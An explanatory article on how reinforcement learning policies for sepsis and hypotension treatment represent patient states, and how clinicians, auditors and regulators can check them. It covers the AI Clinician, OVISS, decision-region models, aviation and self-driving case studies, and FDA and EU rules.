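# Interpretable States and Concepts in Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Decisions

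## How reinforcement learning learns treatment decisions from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a rule for making a series of decisions, using only a score of how things turned out. It suits problems such as board games and much hospital treatment, where each decision changes the situation for the next and the result that matters comes late. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020), a review, counted 21 studies from the 2010s that applied the method to intensive care, 16 of them on drug dosing. A doctor may find such a rule hard to check, and how hard depends largely on how the rule represents the patient's condition.

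### Sepsis and its two uncertain doses

Much of this work concerns sepsis, an extreme immune reaction to an infection that damages the body's own organs (WHO, *Sepsis*, 2024). Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in their review *Sepsis*, cite a model-based estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths worldwide in 2021. Patients need antibiotics, and many also need treatment for falling blood pressure. Doctors mainly treat it with fluid through a drip, which fills the blood vessels, and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten them.

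Too much fluid or too high a dose of vasopressors can do harm. Sepsis makes blood vessels leak, so the benefit of a dose of fluid is often largely gone within an hour, while the water stays in the lungs and other tissues (Araghi, 2026, *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*). In roughly half of unstable intensive care patients at any given moment, more fluid would not make the heart pump more blood. Vasopressors can leave organs short of blood.

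The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline panel, suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, though it rates the evidence as low in certainty. For patients whose organs still get too little blood after that, it accepts giving further fluid either generously or sparingly. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, randomising 1,000 emergency patients to early vasopressors with little fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The median patient in both groups spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). But this trial and the other large ones compared fixed strategies, and Araghi points out that none of them tested whether fitting the volume to the individual patient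 would work better.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the AI Clinician, a program meant to fit doses to the individual patient. They selected 17,083 adult admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database, open to researchers, of 61,532 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They used a random 80% of the selected admissions for learning and the rest for testing. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and at every step the program had to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor.

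The *state* is the description of the patient that the program uses to make that choice. For each step the team had 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment so far. They then sorted similar steps into 750 groups using *k*-means clustering. This algorithm places 750 centres among the data, assigns every step to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group is one state, and a patient is in exactly one of them at each step until reaching one of two further states, discharge or death.

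An *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. The team divided each drug's doses into five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors actually gave, which makes 25 possible actions. The top fluid level begins at 530 mL in four hours.

The *reward*, or score, was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and zero at every earlier step. Critics asked why the reward was not based on something quicker to measure, such as blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that treatments which improve such short-term readings can worsen survival, and that experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". The drawback of scoring only survival is that no single dose gets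 its own score.

A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Here it is a table of 750 rows, each with one recommended pair of doses. A policy can also be a neural network that maps the measurements directly to an action, without clusters. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) uses such a network, also for sepsis.

The *action value*, or Q-value, links today's dose to survival weeks later. It is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. A *discount factor*, γ, reduces rewards more the later they come. The team set it at 0.99 per step so that late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones. If the outcome is 18 steps away, a reward of 100 for survival counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about 83, and a reward of −100 for death counts as about −83.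 A dose that gives the patient an 80% chance of survival then has an action value of 83 × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 50. A dose with an 85% chance has an action value of about 58, so the policy picks that one.

To get these values the team first counted. Of all the times that patients in state *s* received action *a*, how often were they in state *s′* four hours later? The frequencies give the transition probabilities *T*, and the action values then follow from

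$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where *R(s′)* is the reward for arriving in *s′* and *V(s′)* is the value of carrying on from there under the policy. The computer starts with a random policy, works out the values, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes.

On average, the policy called for less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a second set of records, from 128 American hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The later trial by Peake and colleagues tested a shift in the same direction in a whole group of patients in shock, and the patients did not gain any days out of hospital. If the AI Clinician has an advantage, it would probably have to come from choosing the right patients for the shift, so the information it uses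 about each patient is even more important.

### Learning from what doctors already did

A program learning a board game can try a bad move and lose, but nobody may experiment this way with patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that trying a new strategy without evidence that it might be better would mean experimenting with people's lives. So the program learns from decisions that doctors have already made. Researchers call the doctors' way of deciding the *behaviour policy*.

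Hospital records show outcomes only for the treatments patients received. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on sepsis data, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. These patients nearly always get aggressive treatment, and they often die. Because the data include almost no untreated patients this sick, the algorithm had no evidence to rule out that minimal treatment might work better. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this problem by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

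Even so, 17,083 admissions provide few examples of each possible decision. The learning set held about 13,700 of them, with some 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 steps in total. That averages about ten steps for each combination of the 750 states and 25 actions. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237 states, the program recommends an action that doctors chose at most 5% of the time, or at most about 13 times in a state of average size.

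The records can also mislead if the state omits something the doctors knew. Sicker patients get stronger treatment and die more often. If the state does not capture how sick they were, the treatment itself appears to cause the deaths. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can prove that the state contains everything it should, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether it does.

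Researchers judge the finished policy by *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records of decisions made under another. The usual methods give most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. By this kind of estimate, the AI Clinician did better than the doctors, though other researchers soon disputed this. Its developers called it a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device.

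### One patient in three forms

In this invented example, a 64-year-old woman weighing 70 kg has pneumonia and sepsis. Over the last four hours her heart rate has averaged 118 and her mean arterial pressure 58 mm Hg. Her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, is 4.1 mmol/L. Her oxygen saturation is 91%. She has passed 90 mL of urine, received 400 mL of fluid, and is on noradrenaline at 0.10 µg per kilogram per minute. A policy could receive her condition in any of the forms below, each of which is a different *state representation*.

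| Form | What enters the policy | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | 64, 70, 118, 58, 4.1, 91, 90, 400, 0.10 and some forty more numbers | Whether each number agrees with her chart |
| Cluster number | 412 | Which past patients were in cluster 412, what they received and how many survived |
| Four concepts | Low blood pressure: yes. Raised lactate: yes. Low urine output: yes. Already on a high vasopressor dose: no | Whether each statement is true of her, and whether the advice makes sense in the light of all four |

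The raw vector keeps the most detail and is good for catching faulty data. A nurse could notice, for example, that the lactate value is from this morning. The AI Clinician's data can include such old values because its developers carried readings forward for a limited time when new ones were missing. But if a neural network turns the 48 numbers into a dose, people cannot tell from the inputs, even when they are correct, which of them mattered or how they combined.

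A rule that uses the cluster number is simple to follow, since anyone can look up row 412, but the number is hard to interpret. It identifies the cluster centre nearest to her across all 48 variables, so she may share it with a patient whose blood pressure is normal but who resembles her in most other ways. The grouping also depends on chance. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their sepsis data into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, compared with 4% for random guessing among 25 actions. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. These figures do not apply directly to the AI Clinician, which used finer clusters, but its developers also built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one that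 scored best in their evaluation, which is the only version where cluster 412 exists.

A *concept* is a named property of the situation that a person can understand and check, and that is usually either true or false. Each of the four in the table needs a cut-off. Low blood pressure can mean a mean arterial pressure under 65 mm Hg, raised lactate a level above 2 mmol/L, and low urine output less than 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, all thresholds that Peake and colleagues used in their trial. A high vasopressor dose could mean one above 0.22 µg per kilogram per minute, the boundary between two of the AI Clinician's dose levels. Suppose the policy advises more noradrenaline and no more fluid. A doctor at the bedside can check the four statements in seconds. If the pump is running at 0.50, the last statement is wrong and the advice rests on an error. The doctor can also see that none of the statements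 concerns the patient's lungs, although her oxygen saturation of 91% bears directly on how much fluid she can tolerate. Concepts lose information like this because four yes-or-no statements can distinguish at most 16 kinds of patient, and the policy cannot use anything they leave out.

### Explaining afterwards, or building on readable states

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician's decisions "clinically interpretable", meaning that they could be explained afterwards. They trained a second model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), to predict from the patient's measurements whether the policy would give a drug. They then ranked the measurements by how much this second model relied on them. Clinically sensible measurements mostly ranked highest.

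When critics objected to this method, Komorowski and colleagues defended it as a way to compare the factors that influence the policy's choices with those that influence the doctors'. They agreed, however, that it "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient". The ranking averages over thousands of patients, so it can't explain the policy's choice for the woman with pneumonia. It also describes the random forest, which can predict the policy's choices well while reaching them in a different way. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine* (Banumathi, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) still lists such stand-in models among the usual ways of dealing with opaque systems.

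The alternative is to build the policy on readable states from the start. If the program computes each dose from the four concepts alone, nobody has to reconstruct what the decision was based on. This does not make the whole system transparent, because the concepts still have to be computed from the raw data, which may take a neural network for concepts more complex than low blood pressure. A readable rule can also lead to poor treatment.

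The AI Clinician shows why the state deserves this attention. Its policy is a table that can be printed in full, so it isn't a black box in the usual sense, but a doctor would learn very little from reading row 412. Gottesman and colleagues advise asking expert clinicians whether the state looks reasonable for making the decision or lacks something important. A doctor can answer that about four named concepts, but can say little about the number 412 until someone translates it back into measurements.

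## Why medicine and other safety-critical fields want decisions they can check

A doctor who follows a program's advice still orders the drug herself and is accountable if the patient is harmed. Doctors want to be able to check a program's decisions for mostly practical reasons. They want to stop a bad decision in time, find out afterwards what went wrong and who was responsible, learn from a good decision, and comply with the law. Pilots and the makers of self-driving cars have similar reasons, which two well-documented crashes illustrate.

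### Stopping a bad decision, and explaining it afterwards

A learned policy can give dangerous advice without malfunctioning, as when Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Any intensive care doctor would reject that advice. A slightly unusual dose is harder to judge, because it may be a mistake or reflect a pattern the doctor has missed. To tell which, she needs to know what led the policy to recommend it.

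Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air by about 21 degrees. A program called MCAS, designed to act when that angle became too steep, repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed a fixed rule that could be stated in one sentence, but the crew did not know it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 accident report that the flight manuals and pilot training gave no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for crews to respond. A warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed also failed to appear because Boeing had not enabled it correctly, so the crew did not know that MCAS was acting on a wrong reading.

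In the second case, readable records helped investigators. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had recorded how its software labelled each object, so the US National Transportation Safety Board could reconstruct the failure in its 2019 report. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict a collision until it was too late to avoid one. Its designers also had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers can correct such specific faults. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly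 into braking, there would have been no labels to examine.

The labels showed which part had failed, but not who was to blame. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the test driver, whose job was to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A doctor supervising a treatment policy could similarly be blamed for its mistakes, and she would struggle to supervise it properly without seeing what it is responding to.

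### When to add vasopressin

Researchers also hope that a learned policy will teach doctors something, especially where medicine has no good answer yet. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that the patient needs vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it. One open question is when to give vasopressin, a hormone used as a second vasopressor, to a patient already on noradrenaline. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study published in JAMA and known as OVISS, applied reinforcement learning to this question, using the records of 14,453 patients with septic shock in 232 US hospitals. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at the 227 other hospitals.

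The state described one hour of a patient's stay, using 14 measurements and fixed details such as age, weight and earlier illnesses. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review on a website about intensive care research, lists nearly all of the 14. They include the time since shock began, the noradrenaline dose, mean arterial pressure, lactate, two blood tests of kidney function, urine output and fluid received. Others record whether the patient was on steroids, a ventilator or a machine replacing the kidneys. Another is the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems and has a total from 0 to 24. The model's only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin.

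The AI Clinician's reward counted only survival, but this one also gave points for short-term improvement. Each hour of survival earned 1 point, and each fall in the SOFA score earned 3. An improvement in lactate, blood pressure or noradrenaline dose earned 1, and death subtracted 20. The Bottom Line points out that, oddly, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, while one who dies there after 44 hours also ends up with 24 (44 minus 20).

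In the 227 other hospitals, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The model also usually recommended starting it at a lower noradrenaline dose, with a median of 0.20 µg per kilogram per minute against the doctors' 0.37. The team checked the records hour by hour to see whether the doctors' decisions matched the model's recommendations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when they matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so this does not mean 19% fewer deaths. No doctor in the study used the model's recommendations to treat a patient, and Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone does.

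### What a clinician could check in OVISS

Doctors can look up and understand every measurement in the OVISS state, which is an improvement on a cluster number. The team also calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a model's output. The inputs that most influenced the advice to start vasopressin were time since the start of shock, SOFA score, noradrenaline dose and lactate, which are probably the same four that doctors would have named.

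The published results do not include a rule that a doctor could apply, and the ranking, like the AI Clinician's, does not explain the advice for an individual patient. The woman with pneumonia has a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, well above the median of 2.5 at which the model started vasopressin, but her noradrenaline dose of 0.10 is half the median. Her doctor can't tell which of the two would affect the model's advice more.

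With a written rule, her doctor would know what to expect. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to judging medical AI studies that uses OVISS as its example, suggests possible rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L or when the noradrenaline dose exceeds 0.25. This patient meets the first condition but not the second, so her doctor can see why the two rules lead to different decisions.

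Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their model with three simple rules for starting vasopressin: lactate above 4, noradrenaline above 0.7, or mean arterial pressure under 65 mm Hg at least 12 hours into shock. All three were associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' decisions. Murray and colleagues object that the rules were not clinically relevant, since guidelines and other evidence favour starting earlier. If so, the comparison is weak evidence that readable rules in general are more dangerous. Nobody tested the earlier thresholds or a simpler model, so OVISS does not show whether a rule short enough to fit on a card would have done as well.

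Murray and colleagues also criticise what the state leaves out. The method relies on the *Markov assumption*, that a patient's future depends only on the current state and the action taken. The model therefore treats patients alike if they differ only in ways the state does not record, a problem called *state aliasing*. For example, one patient may have just received the right antibiotic and be improving, while another has an undrained abscess and is getting worse. Their 14 measurements could be the same for an hour, and the model would give both the same advice. OVISS recorded neither antibiotics nor whether doctors had dealt with the source of infection. The Bottom Line adds that it lacked heart ultrasound, the patient's response to fluid, and how fast colour returns to the skin after pressure. A doctor can at least see that this information is missing, as with the four concepts.

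It is harder to tell whether the model's advice reflects something about patients or about the hospitals that supplied its training data. Doctors at the Californian hospitals typically started vasopressin when the patient's noradrenaline dose was 0.14, compared with 0.6 at the 18 Pennsylvanian hospitals in the study. A doctor in Pittsburgh who sees a recommendation to start vasopressin at a noradrenaline dose of 0.2 could reasonably wonder whether the model has picked up Californian habits, and couldn't find out from a ranking of its inputs.

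Some of the advice may also have little precedent anywhere. The team used fitted Q-iteration, which trains a prediction model to estimate action values instead of keeping a table of them. The model gives an estimate even for an action that no doctor took in a similar state, and The Bottom Line notes that OVISS applied no penalty to such actions. The reviewer still favours trying a reinforcement learning model on real patients, as long as a person checks that its decisions are not dangerous.

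The estimated benefit is also fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. An unrecorded difference between patients could explain the whole benefit if it were linked to both matching care and death by a factor of about 1.46. Murray and colleagues advise caution because the benefit is larger than earlier research would suggest. Pooled results from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no effect.

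Doctors have learned fairly general lessons from OVISS so far. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study supported starting vasopressin earlier, which she said the guidelines already recommended, but did not show that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that the model may also respond to subtle features of the illness that doctors weigh differently. If so, those features would be the most valuable thing to learn from it, but without a readable rule doctors can't identify them, teach them to colleagues or test them in a trial.

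### What regulators ask

In the United States, whether a doctor can check a program's advice affects how strictly the government regulates the program. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final but non-binding guidance from January. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

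To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The agency adds that it helps to see how the software's logic applied to that patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because doctors can't find out which key variables influenced its suggestions.

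A program advising on vasopressin would probably fail too, no matter how readable its state is. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It counts software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device. It also warns that urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A law firm's analysis, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Software that fails the condition is not illegal, but its developer has to follow the rules for medical devices.

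The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for hospitals and other users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state a system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", give information that helps explain its output.

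The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Neither article requires a policy that people can read. A developer could argue that a SHAP ranking and a stop button are enough, and the wording does not clearly rule this out.

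These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set new starting dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group, as the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The same regulation requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components in aviation.

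Medical devices may not have to meet the high-risk requirements even in 2028. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a pending Commission proposal would stop the requirements from applying to them automatically, and the Commission would have to adopt a further act to bring specific ones back. The European Parliament is due to vote on the wider reform of device law in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November. For now, European hospitals can't rely on Articles 13 and 14 to get treatment advice they can check.

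### Five questions for an audit

*Auditing* a decision means checking what the system took into account, which rule produced its action, and whether the action was acceptable. OVISS shows that readable inputs alone are not enough for this. An auditor needs answers to five questions, each requiring its own kind of evidence.

1. *Did the system read the situation correctly?* Someone has to compare the state with the patient. This takes seconds for low blood pressure. It takes more judgement for a statement such as "the infection is under control", which a program may also get wrong more often.

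2. *Which rule led to the action, and did anything else enter?* Suppose a policy appears to use only low blood pressure and raised lactate. If a neural network supplies those two values, they could also carry traces of other information, such as which hospital the patient is in. The stated rule would then be only part of the explanation.

3. *What would it do in other cases?* Sensible advice for the woman with pneumonia does not show what the policy would recommend if her lactate were normal, or for a much sicker patient. An auditor has to look at the policy as a whole, including situations that are rare in the records.

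4. *Is the action good for the patient?* A doctor can understand a rule completely and still not know whether it saves lives. The odds ratio in OVISS addresses this question, though only with evidence from past records.

5. *Would a person catch and correct an error?* The day before Flight 610 crashed, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down, and landed safely. To find out how often doctors would catch a policy's mistakes, researchers have to give doctors faulty advice in an experiment and see what they do.

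## Reducing patient data to a few states that clinicians can inspect

An auditor has to review a whole policy, but few doctors would read all 750 rows of the AI Clinician's table. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a table of only 19 rows for intensive care patients with hypotension, or low blood pressure. Its policy gives advice only in *decision regions*, which are situations where doctors had treated similar patients differently.

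### From 102,844 hours to 19 regions

The team took 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, the database that the AI Clinician also used. Each patient had at least three readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg. The team divided up to 72 hours of each stay into one-hour steps, described each hour with 123 variables, and kept a quarter of the stays for testing. The other 11,739 stays included 102,844 hours with pressure below 65, and the method is limited to those hours. The four possible actions are no treatment, fluids only, vasopressors only, and both.

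The first step is to learn which patients are alike. A random forest picked the 20 variables that best predicted what doctors did, and clinicians added others they thought important. The computer then learned a weight for each variable. The similarity of two patients, *x* and *x′*, is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\lVert w\odot x-w\odot x'\rVert^2\right)$$

To compare two patients, the computer multiplies each variable by its weight *w* and adds up the squared differences. Similarity is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as this sum grows. The computer adjusts the weights until the treatments of similar patients predict a patient's own treatment as well as possible. Patients with a similarity of at least 0.95 count as neighbours. If two patients differ only in lactate, they are neighbours when their values are within 0.23 standard deviations of each other at a weight of 1, or within 2.3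 at a weight of 0.1.

These weights reflect what doctors respond to, which may differ from what determines whether a treatment works. If doctors overlooked a sign that fluid would do harm, that sign would get a low weight, and the method would barely distinguish patients who have it from those who don't.

Next, the method finds where doctors treated similar patients differently. A treatment counts as an option for a patient if at least 20 neighbours received it, and an hour with two or more options is a *decision point*. The method puts all decision points in one group and keeps splitting it. It splits a group if the patients who received different treatments differ too much on average in any variable, because the doctors may then have been treating different kinds of patients. It also splits a group if more than 20% of the paths through it leave and return within three steps, because such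 loops could lead the algorithm to calculate that death can be postponed forever. This produced 19 regions in which more than ten patients had received each of several treatments.

The team then shortened every record by merging consecutive hours in one region into a single visit. They also combined all treatments given during a visit into a single action, so fluids in the first hour and a vasopressor in the third count as "both". They removed hours outside the regions because the policy leaves those to usual care. Each record ends with the patient alive or dead.

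Finally, the team counted how often patients in each region moved to each other region after each treatment, as the AI Clinician's developers had done with their clusters. Nineteen regions and four actions make only 76 combinations, compared with 18,750 for the AI Clinician. A computer can solve a problem this small exactly, without a neural network. However, the solution is exact only for this model of the patients, and the model's probabilities are estimates from records.

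### Three goals, three policies

Zhang and colleagues solved the model three times, each with a different reward, to see whether the advice depended on how they defined success. The first reward was for higher blood pressure in the next region. The second was a penalty equal to the death rate among past patients who received the same treatment in the same region. The third counted only survival to 30 days.

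They scored all three policies on the test records with the same measure, which combined blood pressure during the stay with survival at the end. The best possible score is zero. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of patient records an estimate is effectively based on.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Reward for blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
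| Penalty for death rate | −0.48 | 785 |
| Reward for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

All three policies scored better than the doctors. The score combines blood pressure and deaths, so the gain can't be converted into a number of lives saved. The large effective sample sizes are more impressive, since earlier attempts to learn hypotension treatment from the same data had reached a few hundred at most. The policies choose only among treatments that doctors often gave, so many past patients received the care the policies recommend. The team also capped the largest weights in the calculation, which tends to raise the effective sample size.

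A separate check on lactate was less encouraging. The estimated reduction was 0.08 under two of the policies and 0.06 under the doctors' own decisions, and Zhang and colleagues describe these reductions as similar. They also warn that such estimates cannot guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe, and they treat the results as a reason for clinicians to inspect the policies.

### What inspection found

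A clinician could see all three policies and the doctors' usual choices in one chart. Other charts showed the average measurements in each region and what tended to happen after each treatment. The regions run roughly from the mildest hypotension to the most severe.

The team found that much of the advice made sense. The policies rarely recommended treatment in the mildest regions and were a little more cautious than the doctors overall. Vasopressors, with or without fluids, were the doctors' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions, while the policies recommended them in 7 or 8. The AI Clinician, using records from the same hospital, recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. The patients and actions were different, but the contrast is a reason not to generalize from either result about vasopressors.

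In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were unremarkable. Doctors tended to give vasopressors anyway, and the policy that learned to raise blood pressure also recommended them. The two policies that learned from deaths recommended no treatment. The charts help a doctor see the choice between raising slightly low blood pressure and leaving a fairly stable patient untreated.

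The recommendations for regions 6 and 7 were more worrying. All three policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors, although patients in region 6 had recently received a lot of both and patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressors. Patients in region 6 also needed a high concentration of oxygen, and doctors may withhold fluid from such patients to keep it out of their lungs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policies gave less weight to earlier doses than clinicians do, and that similar cases needed a closer look.

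The most alarming advice was to give no treatment in regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the most severe hypotension. Both the policy rewarded for blood pressure and the one penalised for deaths recommended this, while doctors were divided about what to do.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these patients were beyond saving, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. That could explain why the options would score about equally, but it is a weak reason to prefer no treatment. A lack of untreated patients misled Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm, but it is unlikely to be the cause here because the decision-region method requires examples of each option.

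"No treatment" may look good because the untreated patients were less ill in ways the variables missed. The way the method defines an action could also contribute. A patient whose blood pressure recovers by itself within an hour leaves the region untreated, while one who stays for six hours has far more time to receive fluids, vasopressors or both. "No treatment" could therefore partly identify the patients who recovered quickly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a doctor who knows how the team built the table can propose it, and the team could check it by comparing only the first hour of each visit to the region.

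The team reviewed the notes of 50 patients to learn why their doctors had disagreed with the policy. The notes contained plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular treatments. Clinicians could suggest explanations for the disagreements, but the team could not confirm them from the records.

### How feedback changed the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) described an earlier version in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*. That version used 111 variables, defined hypotension as a systolic pressure below 90 mm Hg, and produced 33 clusters, which ranged in size from 13 to 117,730 decision points. After feedback from clinicians, the team added variables, such as whether a patient's carbon dioxide level was normal. They also limited the method to hours with a mean arterial pressure below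 65 mm Hg, when patients are more likely to need treatment.

In the final version, the policy rewarded for survival scored 0.37 above current practice, up from 0.15 in an earlier round. Zhang and colleagues see the larger gain as a sign that feedback improved the policies, but it may partly come from a change in the data. Feedback also changed which hours were included, which moved the score for current practice from −1.11 in 2021 to −0.67 in 2022.

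The clinicians who inspected the table may not have been independent of the project. The 2021 paper calls them "intensivists", or intensive care doctors, and the 2022 paper mostly just "clinicians". Ryan Kindle of Massachusetts General Hospital and Leo Anthony Celi, who also helped develop the AI Clinician, co-wrote both papers. The team does not report how many clinicians took part in the inspection, what questions they answered or how often they agreed. The study shows that experts can find questionable advice in a table this short, but it does not measure how reliably a doctor who had no part in building the table would find it.

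### Following the majority

When doctors disagree, an alternative to reinforcement learning is to recommend what most of them do. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) trained decision trees to predict doctors' choices. A decision tree uses a series of simple questions to sort patients into groups called leaves. The basic policy recommends the most common treatment in each leaf, and a doctor can read the questions that put a patient there.

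They tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, and 11,482 with sepsis. Arthritis patients usually stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so one tree predicted whether they would switch and another predicted what they would switch to. When patients who were taking no disease-modifying drugs started taking any, they most often took only a TNF inhibitor, which blocks an inflammatory protein. For arthritis, the trees predicted doctors' choices better than a neural network did, scoring 94.9 against 91.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For sepsis, they did slightly worse, scoring 86.8 against 88.1.

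In arthritis, the majority policy had an estimated value of 0.7, compared with −1.1 for current practice. This corresponds to an average disease activity score of about 9.3 instead of 11.1, where 10 separates low from moderate activity. The majority policy's estimate had an effective sample size of 406. Four reinforcement learning policies had effective sample sizes between 3 and 7, so their estimates are almost uninformative.

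The sepsis results were weaker. The majority policy scored 74.1 against 71.6 for current practice, but its effective sample size was only 64, and its scores across repeated splits of the data mostly ranged from 67 to 83. Allowing doctors to choose among the three most common treatments raised the effective sample size to 629 and gave a value of 75.1. A policy that picked treatments at random had the highest score, 97.9, but its effective sample size was 1.6, too small for the estimate to mean much.

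A majority policy can reduce arbitrary differences between doctors, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make. Matsson and colleagues also tried choosing the common treatment with the best average outcome in each leaf. The estimated values rose, but the effective sample sizes fell below 20. If the leaves mix patients who differ in unrecorded ways, this version can fail for the same reasons as the advice in regions 17 and 18.

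### Grouping patients by risk

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) sorts patients by risk of death. It combines 124 clusters, obtained from 27,799 intensive care stays, into low, intermediate and high risk groups. The system recommends no intervention for new patients at low risk and immediate care for those at high risk. It uses reinforcement learning to make recommendations for the intermediate group and for patients with a history in intensive care.

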